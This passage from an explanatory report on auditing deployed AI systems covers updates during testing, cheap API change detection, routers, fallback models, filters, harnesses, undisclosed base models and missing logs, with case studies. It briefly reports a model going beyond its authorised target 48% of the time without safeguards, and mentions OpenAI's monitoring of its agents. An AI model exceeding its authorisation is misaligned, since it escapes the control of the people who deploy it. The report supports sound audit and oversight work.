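Similar confusion arose in 2026 without any fault in the model service. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), Anthropic traced the complaints to three product changes in March and April. Each change reached a different part of the traffic on its own schedule. The API and the weights stayed the same, so an auditor who tested only the API would have found nothing wrong.

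### Emergency measures in the Facebook election study

Randomised experiments usually cope well with change over time, because both groups live through the same events. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a study of Facebook during the 2020 US election, shows how this protection can fail. Guess and colleagues moved some consenting users from Facebook's usual algorithm to a feed with the newest posts first. Those users saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, which suggests that the usual algorithm was keeping some untrustworthy content away from people.

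But Meta, which owns Facebook, had changed the algorithm after the election. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the company had introduced temporary emergency measures to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud, and that the study didn't account for them. Random assignment couldn't cancel out these measures because they changed the algorithm that served as the comparison.

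Suppose that out of every 100 posts, the usual algorithm shows 6 from untrustworthy sources, the emergency version shows 3, and the newest-first feed always shows 5. Switching to the newest-first feed then removes 1 such post in normal times but adds 2 during the emergency. If the emergency covers half of the study, the researchers find an average increase of 0.5, and readers will probably conclude that the usual algorithm shows fewer untrustworthy posts than the newest-first feed, when it actually shows more.

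The original authors responded in an eLetter, a comment that *Science* publishes online, and the editor-in-chief wrote an editorial about the dispute. Courthouse News reported that Michael Wagner, the study's independent observer, told the editor that Facebook had announced the change publicly but that the researchers hadn't discussed it widely. On 6 December, *Science* published a correction to the original article by Guess (2024). So an announcement by the auditee isn't enough unless someone on the audit team reads it and works out which results the change affects.

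### A cut-off date at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that evaluate AI safety, avoided a mixed result differently when they reviewed OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. Each sent one researcher to the company for a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026, according to a Reuters report on CNA. OpenAI was expanding the monitoring system during the pilot, so the evaluators assessed it as it had existed on and before 21 July.

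A cut-off date shows which system the findings describe, but that system was already out of date when the pilot ended. OpenAI says it has since fixed the problems affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators said they hadn't verified the fixes. Someone reading the results in October therefore had independent evidence about the system in July and only OpenAI's word about the fixes. The evaluators would also have to test the later system to find out whether the expansion improved it or introduced new problems.

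### Three thousand tests without a failure

An update does particular damage to a claim about rare failures. Imagine that the auditor asks 3,000 questions to check that the assistant never reveals another resident's personal details, and it never does. This doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

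(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 tests, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

Now the auditor learns that the provider updated the system after test 2,400. Only the last 600 tests apply to the current version, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 3/600, or 0.5%, even though no test has failed. With 50,000 questions a year from residents, that means up to 250 failures instead of 50. To get back to 0.1%, the auditor has to run 2,400 more tests on the new version.

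The bound is weaker if the auditor doesn't know exactly when the update happened. If it happened somewhere between test 2,400 and test 2,900, only the last 100 tests certainly apply to the current version, and the bound is about 3%. Regular checks for updates can narrow that gap. If the auditor spread the 3,000 tests evenly over 30 days, about four ran each hour, so an hourly check that detected the update the next time it ran would leave only about four tests in doubt.

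### Freezes, control questions and random order

The most direct protection is a version freeze, in which the auditee agrees not to change the system until the test is over, or keeps an unchanged copy running for the auditor. The council can freeze its own system prompt and rules database, but only the provider can freeze the model service, including the router and classifiers that a fixed snapshot doesn't cover.

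A freeze also needs exceptions. The council can't keep quoting old benefit rates after 1 April, and nobody should leave a security hole open for the sake of an audit. If the auditor tests a separate frozen copy, the council can keep updating the live system, but after the first update the auditor is again testing a system that nobody uses. It makes sense to keep the freeze short, agree on the exceptions in advance and record the exact time of each one.

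An auditor can check that a system has stayed frozen by repeating a fixed set of control questions throughout the test. *ChatLog* (2023) describes an early version of this idea, in which ChatGPT answered the same questions from 21 benchmarks at daily and monthly intervals. If an update changes the outcome for 5% of questions, a set of 50 control questions has a 92% chance of including at least one of them. If it changes 1%, the chance is only 39%. The auditor should also repeat the set before any update, to measure how much the answers normally vary.

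The auditor has to decide what to compare between versions. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests for which two successive versions choose a different type of outcome, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. This reveals changes of policy that an average score can hide. But it doesn't detect when an assistant still answers but now quotes the wrong amount, so *RADE* recommends scoring correctness as well.

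Asking the questions in random order helps the auditor interpret a change that has already happened. In the example, errors rose from 2 in the first 200 answers to 10 in the last 200. If the auditor had asked all the rent questions first and all the appeals questions second, the rise could have come from the update or from harder questions. Random order should make the two halves about equally hard. Fisher's exact test, which the previous section used for two checkpoints, then gives a p-value of 0.036. That is some evidence that the system got worse, provided the auditor knew the date of the update beforehand and didn't choose the split after seeing the errors.

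### Cheap tests that can run every hour

The identity tests in the previous section can also compare one service on two dates, but running them every hour is expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send only the letter "x" and ask for a single token in reply. Along with the token, some APIs return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers average them over several requests from each period. Their measure of change is

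S = average over tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|.

As in the MMD test, random shuffling shows how large S gets by chance.

An auditor can test for changes to a model even when its API returns no log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) does this with "border inputs", which are prompts where two tokens are tied as the most likely output. At temperature zero, rounding differences decide between the two tokens, so both appear when the auditor repeats the prompt. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, and then only one of them appears.

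The researchers find border inputs by sending very short prompts three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. They sample each of these 50 times as a reference. Later checks sample five border inputs three times each. One prompt wouldn't be enough, because two evenly tied tokens produce three identical answers a quarter of the time even when the model hasn't changed. The probability of this happening by chance on all five prompts is about 1 in 1,000.

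Both teams measured accuracy with the AUC, which is the probability that a test gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The costs are for hourly checks over a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1:

| Method | What the API must return | Cost per year | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities for one token | $0.14 | 0.92 |
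| Border inputs | One token | $2.20 | 0.90 |
| MMD | Answers of 50 tokens | $146 | 0.67 |
| 100 algebra questions | Short answers | $332 | 0.88 |

The border-input result comes from a different set of models and changes, so small differences in AUC mean little, but the differences in cost are much larger. Both cheap methods can often detect a single step of fine-tuning, with an AUC of 0.87 for border inputs.

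Neither method works on every endpoint. Only 23% of the endpoints that the first team could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned log probabilities. The second team found border inputs on 78% of the 131 endpoints it tried, but for some of these it had to pay for extra reasoning tokens. An auditor also can't tell from either test whether the weights, the system prompt or the processors changed.

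Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues checked 189 endpoints every hour for varying periods over more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes occur evenly at that rate, there is about a 3% chance that an endpoint will change during a two-week audit, and about a 19% chance during a three-month audit. None of the suspected changes were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, but two didn't reply and two wouldn't give details, so most of the 37 remain unconfirmed.

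The second team checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found 8 lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, in which the company began answering requests for an older Mistral model with an entirely different model.

Both teams sensibly set strict rules to avoid false alarms, since an hourly test with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about 88 false alarms a year. But the border-input study counted only changes that lasted at least four days, and log-probability tracking compares 24-hour periods. Both methods would probably miss a fault that affects 16% of requests for one hour.

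### Finding the moment of change

Change-point tests look for the point where a series of results starts to behave differently. A common one is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. To detect a rise in the error rate from 3% to 9%, the auditor adds ln(9/3) = 1.10 to a running total for each wrong answer and subtracts 0.064 for each right one. The total never goes below zero, and the auditor raises an alarm when it passes a chosen limit.

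With a limit of 6.9, false alarms come at least 1,000 questions apart on average, but after the error rate triples, the alarm takes roughly 170 questions to sound. If the update comes after question 200 of 400, the alarm will probably sound near the end of the audit or not at all. A lower limit gives faster alarms but more false ones. Log probabilities are usually a better signal than errors because every request provides information, while errors are rare.

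A change-point test can also perform badly on real conversations. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that answers got worse as conversations grew longer, and that CUSUM detected the decline in 6 of 18 conversations with one model and 1 of 18 with another. A gradual decline within a conversation is harder to detect than a sudden update, but the result is still a reason to test a detector on known changes before treating the lack of an alarm as evidence that the system hasn't changed.

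### When old results carry over

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that after an alarm, an auditor may have to suspend the old statistical guarantees and build new ones. Starting over is expensive, so auditees will want to keep the old results. Abraham and Bucknall observe that current rules often refer to a "material" or "substantial" change without clearly specifying when a provider must repeat an evaluation. They propose three triggers for disclosure or re-evaluation: a change in the system's capabilities, a measured drift in its behaviour, and the replacement of a component.

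Evidence about which component changed is often the most useful, because the auditor can use it to decide which tests to repeat. If the council only changes the colour of its website, and the auditor can confirm that the questions still reach the same system, all 3,000 tests remain valid. If it replaces the table of rent limits, answers about appeals should stay the same, but the auditor has to retest everything that uses the table. New weights can affect any answer, so the auditor can't assume that any group of questions is unaffected.

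For common errors, the auditor can put the same questions to both versions. Suppose that on 400 questions, 4 answers go from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The estimated difference in error rates is zero, with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. With two separate samples of 400 and error rates of about 3%, the standard error would be 1.2 points. The old results help because the auditor only has to estimate the difference between versions. *RADE* recommends using a fresh set of questions alongside the permanent one, in case the developer has fixed only the familiar ones.

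The auditor can't save tests this way when failures are rare. If the auditor repeats 600 of the old privacy questions on the new version and again sees no failure, the bound for the new version is 0.5%, the same as if the other 2,400 tests had never been run. To keep the old bound of about 0.1%, the auditor needs a reason to believe that the update couldn't have affected these failures. Matching hashes and an unchanged configuration would be a strong reason, but the provider's assurance that the update was minor would be a weak one, since the load-balancing change of 29 August 2025 was also routine.

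## How do undisclosed components change what an audit measures?

Suppose the council's auditor has confirmed the model version, and nothing changes during the two weeks of testing. The result can still be wrong about the assistant if the auditor doesn't know which other components shape its answers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use the term "abstraction error" for testing one component in isolation and treating the result as if it described the whole system. The error can go in either direction, because the other components can make a system better or worse than its model.

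### System prompts and retrieved documents

Suppose the model on its own gets 3% of residents' questions wrong. One question in ten comes from someone with an appeal under way, and the model gets 12% of those wrong and 2% of the rest. The council's system prompt instructs it to refer everyone with an appeal to the benefits office. If the model always follows this instruction, the only wrong answers left are 2% of the other nine tenths, or 1.8% of all questions. The error rate has fallen by 40%, although the model itself has not changed. Whether this is an improvement depends on how the council's claim defines a correct answer, and in particular on whether a referral counts as one.

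An outsider usually can't read the system prompt. Asking the model to repeat it sometimes works, but the model may refuse or make something up. The rank-based test by Zhu and colleagues can often detect an added prompt but doesn't reveal its wording. The council, however, can show the auditor the text.

The retrieval index is the collection of documents the assistant searches before it answers. If someone loads last year's rent limits into it and a tenth of questions depend on them, the error rate could rise from 3% to about 0.9 × 3% + 10% = 12.7%. Testing the model without the index would also mislead the auditor, because the model would have to guess the current amounts and would probably do worse than the assistant. Outsiders can see part of the index if the assistant cites its sources, but citations show only what the search found. The auditor also needs a dated copy of the index to see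 what the search missed.

### Routers and fallback models

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the router chooses based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". An auditor's carefully worded test questions might therefore reach a different model from the one that answers users' hurried messages. OpenAI also said that it continuously trained the router on signals such as when users switch models and which answers they prefer, so the share of messages each model answers can change even if the models' weights stay the same.

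In the first section's example, a fallback model that answered 20% of questions and got 15% of them wrong raised the assistant's error rate from 3% to 5.4%, above the council's 5% limit. For any share q of questions that goes to this fallback,

error rate = 3% + 12% × q.

The error rate reaches 5% when q, the share of questions that go to the fallback, is one sixth, or about 17%. The claim could be true on a quiet day, when 10% of questions go to the fallback and the error rate is 4.2%, but false on a busy day, when 30% go to the fallback and the error rate is 6.6%.

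An auditor who tests only the whole assistant would need about 19,000 questions for an 80% chance of showing that a system with a 5.4% error rate exceeds 5%. Testing the fallback separately takes far fewer questions. About 12 of 80 fallback answers would be wrong, and a model with a 5% error rate would produce that many errors less than once in 1,000 audits. The auditor could then report that the claim holds only while the fallback's share stays small. The limit on that share would still be uncertain, because 12 errors in 80 answers are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 8% to 25%. Even if the main model's 3% error rate were exact, the limit could be anywhere from 9% to 40%.

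Some switches between models are easy to see. In the Claude apps, Anthropic currently sends blocked Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 requests about biology, chemistry and the life sciences to Opus 5, and blocked requests about offensive hacking techniques to Opus 4.8. The user gets a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. Constellation Research reported that the downgrades drew a backlash when Fable 5 launched, and that Anthropic promised to make the switch to Opus 4.8 visible.

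A model switch can distort a test even when it is visible. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, after a switch the less capable model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Suppose the council's assistant worked this way and 1% of questions triggered a switch. If every resident asked ten questions in one conversation and nobody switched back, the less capable model would write about 5.3% of the answers. An auditor who opened a new conversation for each question would measure 1%. Separate conversations, recommended in the previous section for detecting misrouted requests, would miss most of this effect, so the auditor should also run some conversations of realistic length.

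### Filters that block a request

A filter can react to text that the user never wrote. Anthropic's checks also cover Claude's memory, search results, files and content from connected services. If the council's provider used similar checks, a document in the retrieval index could trigger a block, and an auditor could not explain it from the resident's question and the system prompt alone.

Blocks are also easy to miss in the data. According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, a blocked API request returns status 200, the standard web code for success, with "refusal" as the reason for stopping. Monitoring software that counts only failed requests would therefore miss it.

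Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) shows how a provider's filters can affect a score. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, tested several companies' models on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. OpenAI's filters blocked GPT-5.4 on 5 of the tasks, and Cursor scored these as zero. GPT-5.4 got 66.5%, compared with the 75.1% that OpenAI reported. The blocked tasks account for at most 5.6 points of the gap, so something else must explain at least 3 points, most likely the harness, which is the software that runs the model on the tasks.

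Scoring the refusals as zero is right if the claim is about what Cursor's customers get, because a customer whose request is refused gets no solution. If the claim is about the model's ability, the five refused tasks should be treated as missing data, and the auditor should report the score with and without them.

### One model, two harnesses

A harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. Results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, show how much a harness can affect a score. The benchmark scores models on how efficiently they solve the games compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two headline scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

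With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which means that it condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off. ARC Prize tested both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
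|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The headline scores differ in effort as well as harness, since the Standard harness scored 62.7% at max effort and the Provider Adapter scored 99.9% at high. This difference in effort matters little here, because the gap with both at max is still 35.9 points. The table also shows that the effect of one component can depend on another. Going from low to max effort adds 45.2 points with the Standard harness but only 0.6 with the Provider Adapter, where the model has almost no room left to improve. An auditor who tested only one harness would badly misjudge how much reasoning effort matters with the other.

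ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see how a model performs with the features its developer built for it. OpenAI argued in July for testing with those features. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

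OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but its explanation is plausible, and ARC Prize's later results for Astra support it. OpenAI reported scores only with both settings off and with both on, so readers can't tell how much each setting contributed. The better-performing harness is also harder to audit in one respect, because ARC Prize can read the notes that Astra carries forward but not the hidden reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves.

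A score reported without its harness is easy to misuse. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own launch article, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. On that harness, Astra's score was about 8 times Sol's, not 13 times. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now distinguishes the two harnesses.

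### A base model from another company

Cursor's March 2026 announcement of its model Composer 2 didn't mention that the company had built it on another firm's model. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that a developer named Fynn found out within hours by sending Cursor's network traffic through a proxy, a program that can record what passes through it. The traffic included a model name containing "kimi-k2p5", which refers to Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well, so an auditor who tried the same method a little later would not have found the name.

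Both companies confirmed the name found in the request, which would have been weak evidence by itself. Willison (2026) reproduced a statement in which Moonshot said it was proud to provide the foundation and that Cursor used its model under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger said it was a mistake not to disclose the base model at the start. Cursor's technical report names Kimi K2.5 and describes the further training, and the company named the same base for its next model, Composer 2.5.

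An auditor who knows the base model can estimate how much the new developer added. On CursorBench, a test drawn from Cursor's own programming sessions, the base model, Kimi K2.5, scored 36.0% and Composer 2 scored 61.3%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public programming benchmark, the estimated gain depends on the harness. Composer 2 scored 73.7% in Cursor's harness. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% in the same harness, which gives a gain of 8.6 points, but its developer reported 73.0%, which gives a gain of only 0.7 points. The 8.6-point estimate is fairer because both models used the same harness, although Cursor designed that harness for its own models.

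An auditor can also look up the base model's known weaknesses and test whether the new model inherited them. But the base model's test results can't replace tests of the finished model. According to VentureBeat, Cursor's Lee Robinson said about three quarters of the computation behind Composer 2 went into Cursor's own training. That training could have removed old weaknesses or added new ones.

### How much agent developers disclose

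For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 pieces of public information about each of 30 prominent AI agents. They found nothing for 227 (17%) of the 1,350 entries, which include basics such as price and release date. The share was higher for safety, evaluation and social impact, where 135 of 240 entries (56%) had no public information.

The developers of 23 agents kept the whole product closed, while the other seven published their framework or harness. Most of the agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, but only four had their own system card (a developer's report on tests and risks). Buyers of the rest may have to rely on documents about the underlying model, which Staufer and colleagues warn could give them false assurance.

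HubSpot's Breeze, which lets businesses set up their own agents, is a typical case. It automatically selects among OpenAI models and has a protective filter. A security company tested it, but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results. An outsider therefore knows that routing and a filter exist, but not how either affects the answers. The index covers only public information as of the end of 2025, so an auditor with a contract might learn more. Staufer and colleagues gave the developers four weeks to correct their entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

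### Testing the whole and the parts

To check the council's claim about the answers residents receive, the auditor should test the whole deployed assistant. Cursor evaluates its own models in a similar way, by running a fixed version of its production servers and its app. But this test alone doesn't show which part to fix if the assistant fails, and a passing result may no longer hold after the router or filter changes. The auditor should also test the model with as few of the other components as possible, and report the two results separately.

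A comparison of two models should state whether safeguards were active for each. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and that Astra did so in 0% of cases. It is unclear from this sentence whether Astra also ran without them. If it did, the models differ greatly, but if it didn't, some of the improvement could come from the safeguards.

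An auditor can find out what each component contributes by using a factorial design, which switches components on and off in different combinations. ARC Prize's table shows results from such a design, with two harnesses and six effort levels. Testing one change at a time from a single starting point could have missed that effort matters much more with one harness than with the other.

The drawback is the number of combinations. Seven components that can each be on or off give 2⁷ = 128 configurations, or 51,200 questions at 400 per configuration. A fractional factorial design reduces this number by testing a carefully chosen subset. With 8 configurations, each component is on in four and off in four, so the auditor can compare 1,600 answers with 1,600 others. At error rates of around 4%, the standard error of the difference is 0.7 percentage points. If the auditor instead split the same 3,200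 questions between a baseline and seven configurations that each changed one component, the standard error would be 1.4 points.

This saving depends on the components not affecting each other much. With only 8 configurations, the auditor can't separate the effect of a router from the combined effect of, for example, a filter and a retrieval index. With 16, the auditor can separate each component's own effect from the combined effect of any two components. Given the Astra results, testing the extra 8 configurations seems worthwhile. An auditor also can't turn off every component. The council can remove its own system prompt, but only the provider can turn off the provider's filters, and an auditor can replace a harness only with a simpler one.

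### Manifests, bills of materials and Annex IV

Before designing any of these tests, the auditor needs to know which components exist. A configuration manifest for the council's assistant could include the following:

| Component | What to record | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Full text and date of last edit | Council |
| Retrieval index | Every document, with its date and hash | Council |
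| Router | Version, rules and share of questions sent to each model | Contractor |
| Fallback model | Snapshot name and what triggers it | Contractor or provider |
| Filters | Version, topics covered and what follows a block | Provider |
| Harness | Version, tools, memory and reasoning effort | Contractor |
| Base model | Name, supplier and any further training | Provider |

Software companies already use a related document, the bill of materials, which lists a product's parts so that customers can check for any with known flaws. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. SPDX 3.0 has separate profiles for AI models and datasets, and CycloneDX has included machine-learning models since version 1.5. An entry can give a component's supplier, version and hash. CycloneDX also has a field for a component's "ancestors", where Cursor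 could have listed Kimi K2.5.

A bill of materials can't replace the manifest, because it describes what a product contains rather than what ran during a test. It might list the fallback model without showing that this model answered 20% of the questions. Because the auditee writes both documents, a component missing from one will probably be missing from the other. The auditor can check some entries directly, for example by hashing the files or comparing the listed models with the names in the log.

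The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document some of this information once its rules for those systems apply. In the Act, a provider is the company that develops the system or puts its name on it. Under Annex IV, the technical documentation must include the system's version and how it relates to earlier versions, the versions of relevant software, and the hardware, software and other AI systems it interacts with. The provider must also explain how the software components fit together, which pre-trained systems or tools from other companies it used, and how it modified them. Other required items include signed and dated test reports and the changes made during the system's life.

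A developer in Cursor's position would therefore have to document its base model if its product were high-risk. But Annex IV doesn't mention system prompts, routers or fallback models by name. A thorough provider would describe them as part of the architecture, but others might write something too general for anyone to reproduce a test from it. The documentation is for authorities and assessment bodies, not the public. If the council were in the EU, an assistant that only answers questions would probably not count as high-risk, but a system that decided who qualifies for housing benefit would.

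### Can the auditee keep its components secret?

Auditees have some good reasons not to publish all this. If a company publishes the exact rules of a security filter, attackers can use them to find a way around it. This is a reason to keep the rules from the public, but not from an auditor who has promised confidentiality. The auditor can report how often the filter blocks harmless questions without explaining how to defeat it. The rules could still leak, so the company may reasonably insist that only a few people see them, on its own premises. A company seldom needs to hide that a filter exists. Anthropic, for example, publishes which topics trigger a fallback and which model takes over, but keeps the classifiers private.

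Companies also want to protect trade secrets, such as a system prompt or harness. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, penetration testers and potential buyers under controlled terms. They suggest the same for AI, including letting only part of the audit team see some material under a strict nondisclosure agreement. If a supplier won't share even this much, financial companies that buy AI systems will probably still need enough information to show how the model, its inputs and its outputs relate, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. For a router, a record of which questions went to which model might be enough, without the code.

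Confidential disclosure works less well when readers need to know which component was used. Suppose a customer's rules forbid software built on models from certain countries. If Cursor had told only an auditor that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, the auditor could have tested Composer 2 properly, but the customer still could not have applied its rules. The audit report would have to name the base model, or at least state whether the product meets those rules.

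A supplier's contract is the hardest obstacle, because the auditee may not have the right to share the information. Even if the council is willing to show the auditor everything, its contract could forbid it to pass on the provider's description of the filters. A nondisclosure agreement between the council and the auditor doesn't lift that restriction, since the provider hasn't agreed to it. The council needs the provider's consent, ideally secured at purchase, as Cobbe and colleagues propose. But Pinsent Masons notes that a buyer of an existing product has less influence over its design than one that commissions its own, and a single council will probably have to accept a large provider's standard terms. If those terms rule out disclosure, the auditor can still test the deployed assistant, but can't tell whether the provider's filters or its model caused a particular failure.

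## Which records does an audit need, and what if they are missing?

A configuration manifest lists the parts of the council's assistant. To explain one answer, an auditor also needs to know what those parts did when the resident asked the question. The best evidence is a log made at the time.

Suppose the resident from the first section asked the assistant on 3 April whether her benefit would change now that her son had turned eighteen. An adult son living at home reduces her benefit, so in December the council finds that it has overpaid her and asks for the money back. She replies that the assistant told her nothing would change. The council now has to find out whether the assistant said this and, if so, why.

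### What a log entry has to contain

| What to log | What the council can't establish without it |
|---|---|
| Time, with time zone | Whether an employee had already loaded the new April rules when she asked |
| Exact input, including earlier messages and files | Whether she mentioned that her son still lived at home |
| Retrieved material | Whether the search found the rule on adult children, an old version of it, or neither |
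| Component versions | Whether the main model or the fallback model answered, and under which system prompt |
| Settings | Whether a length limit cut off a last sentence telling her to report the change |
| Output, as she saw it | Whether the answer was "nothing changes" or "nothing changes until you report it" |
| Tool calls, with inputs and results | Whether the assistant gave a benefit calculator the wrong age |
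| Human action | Whether an employee corrected the answer by email the next day |

A single missing field can keep an auditor from finding out who was responsible. Without the retrieved material, for example, the auditor can't tell whether an employee had loaded an old rule or the model had failed to apply the right one. Updating the council's documents would fix only the first problem.

Logs for a text-only assistant are cheap to store. If each entry takes up 20 kilobytes, 50,000 questions a year fill one gigabyte. The council can also keep one copy of each version of a retrieved document and log its hash, instead of copying the document into every entry.

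### Why a record may be missing

When an auditee says that it doesn't have a record, the auditor should find out why, because the next step depends on the reason.

The council may never have made the record. If its software didn't store the retrieved documents, the auditor needs to find evidence elsewhere or run a new test.

If the council made the record and later deleted it, copies may survive in a backup, with the contractor or on the resident's phone. The auditor should ask for the deletion rule and the dates it was applied. A deletion on the usual schedule is less suspicious than one just after a complaint.

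Sometimes the record exists but nothing links it to the answer. The council's log might contain the question while the provider's log contains the model version, with no shared request number. The auditor then has to match them by time, which a shared number would make unnecessary. At 50,000 questions a year, spread over ten hours a day, about 14 arrive each hour. If the two clocks could differ by up to five minutes in either direction, an average of 2.3 other requests fall within the ten-minute window, and only about one answer in ten has a unique match. If the clocks agree to within a second, over 99% have one.

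Finally, the council or the provider may have the record and refuse to hand it over. The auditor can ask for a list of what they are withholding and the reason for each item, and should report any refusal.

### Deleted faces in South Wales

In the Court of Appeal case *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), routine deletion made it impossible to check a system for bias from its own records. South Wales Police used cameras to scan passers-by, and software alerted officers when a face resembled one on a watchlist. British public bodies must consider whether their policies could lead to discrimination by race or sex. Ed Bridges brought the case, arguing that the force had not done this properly.

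A police officer reviewed about a year of deployments, in which the software raised 290 alerts, 82 correct and 208 false. About 98% of the people in both groups were "white north European", and he concluded that he had seen no bias. The court found this insufficient because he had counted only people who triggered an alert. The system deleted everyone else's data almost immediately. To check for bias, the force would have needed to know the race and sex of everyone it scanned. The court accepted that this was impossible, because the deletion was itself a safeguard.

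Comparing false alert rates between groups requires the deleted data, as some invented totals show. Of the 208 false alerts, about 205 involved white north Europeans and 3 involved other people. Suppose the cameras scanned 100,000 people. If 5,000 of them belonged to other groups, the false alert rate would be 0.06% for those groups and 0.22% for white north Europeans. If only 500 did, the rates would be 0.6% and 0.21%, so the software would be about three times as likely to wrongly flag people from other groups. The surviving records are compatible with both cases. Even with the real totals, three false alerts would be too few for a precise estimate of the rate for other groups.

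The figures for men and women are also easy to misread. The software produced 84 false alerts for women and 124 for men, so if equal numbers of each walked past, it wrongly flagged women less often. But 82% of the alerts for women were false, compared with 66% for men, which looks like bias against women. A number of the women's false alerts involved mainly two faces on the watchlist that were so generic they matched many passers-by.

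The court held that the force had not done everything it reasonably could to find out whether the software was biased, though the court made no finding that it was. The manufacturer had refused to release details of its training data for commercial reasons. The court thought this might be understandable, but the force still had to meet its own legal duty.

One way to test such a system without keeping the public's faces is to recruit volunteers who agree to have their data stored. The auditor then knows how many people from each group walked past the cameras. However, volunteers may be easier to recognise than a real crowd, for example if they look towards the camera.

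### The crash file that Tesla couldn't find

In *Benavides v Tesla*, the auditee, Tesla, wrongly said that it didn't have a record. On 25 April 2019, a Tesla crashed in Florida while its driver was using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The car had saved a "collision snapshot", which included what its cameras had detected.

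Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded the snapshot to Tesla's servers right after the crash, received a confirmation and marked its own copy for deletion. Electrek (2025) reports that the upload happened within about three minutes of the crash. Tesla's cars normally delete snapshots after a successful upload, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Radical Scope of Tesla’s Data Hoard*.

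Tesla told the plaintiffs for years that it couldn't produce the file. In October 2024, a hacker working for them opened a forensic copy of the data on the car's Autopilot computer. Within minutes, he found important data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. He could still find the data because marking a file for deletion usually removes only the record of where the file is stored, and the contents remain until something overwrites them.

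The evidence could easily have been lost. Tesla had suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it contained, but this can trigger automatic software updates, which might overwrite the file. According to Tesla's records, the computer had already been on during a police inspection about two months after the crash, although the technician who handled it denied this. An auditor who needs data from a device should therefore copy its memory before anyone turns it on. Even this may not work in future, as the hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has tightened access, so he couldn't extract the data after a similar crash today.

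It is unclear what happened to the copy on Tesla's servers. Tesla later said in court that it had the data all along, but an employee on the Autopilot team testified that someone had probably deleted that copy. The judge found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the file on purpose, but she made Tesla pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering the data. In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% liable and awarded $243 million, and Tesla said it would appeal. Tesla's lawyer argued that the recovered file showed the driver had time to react, while the plaintiffs' lawyer argued that it showed the car had failed to warn him.

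### 1,300 transcripts in six days

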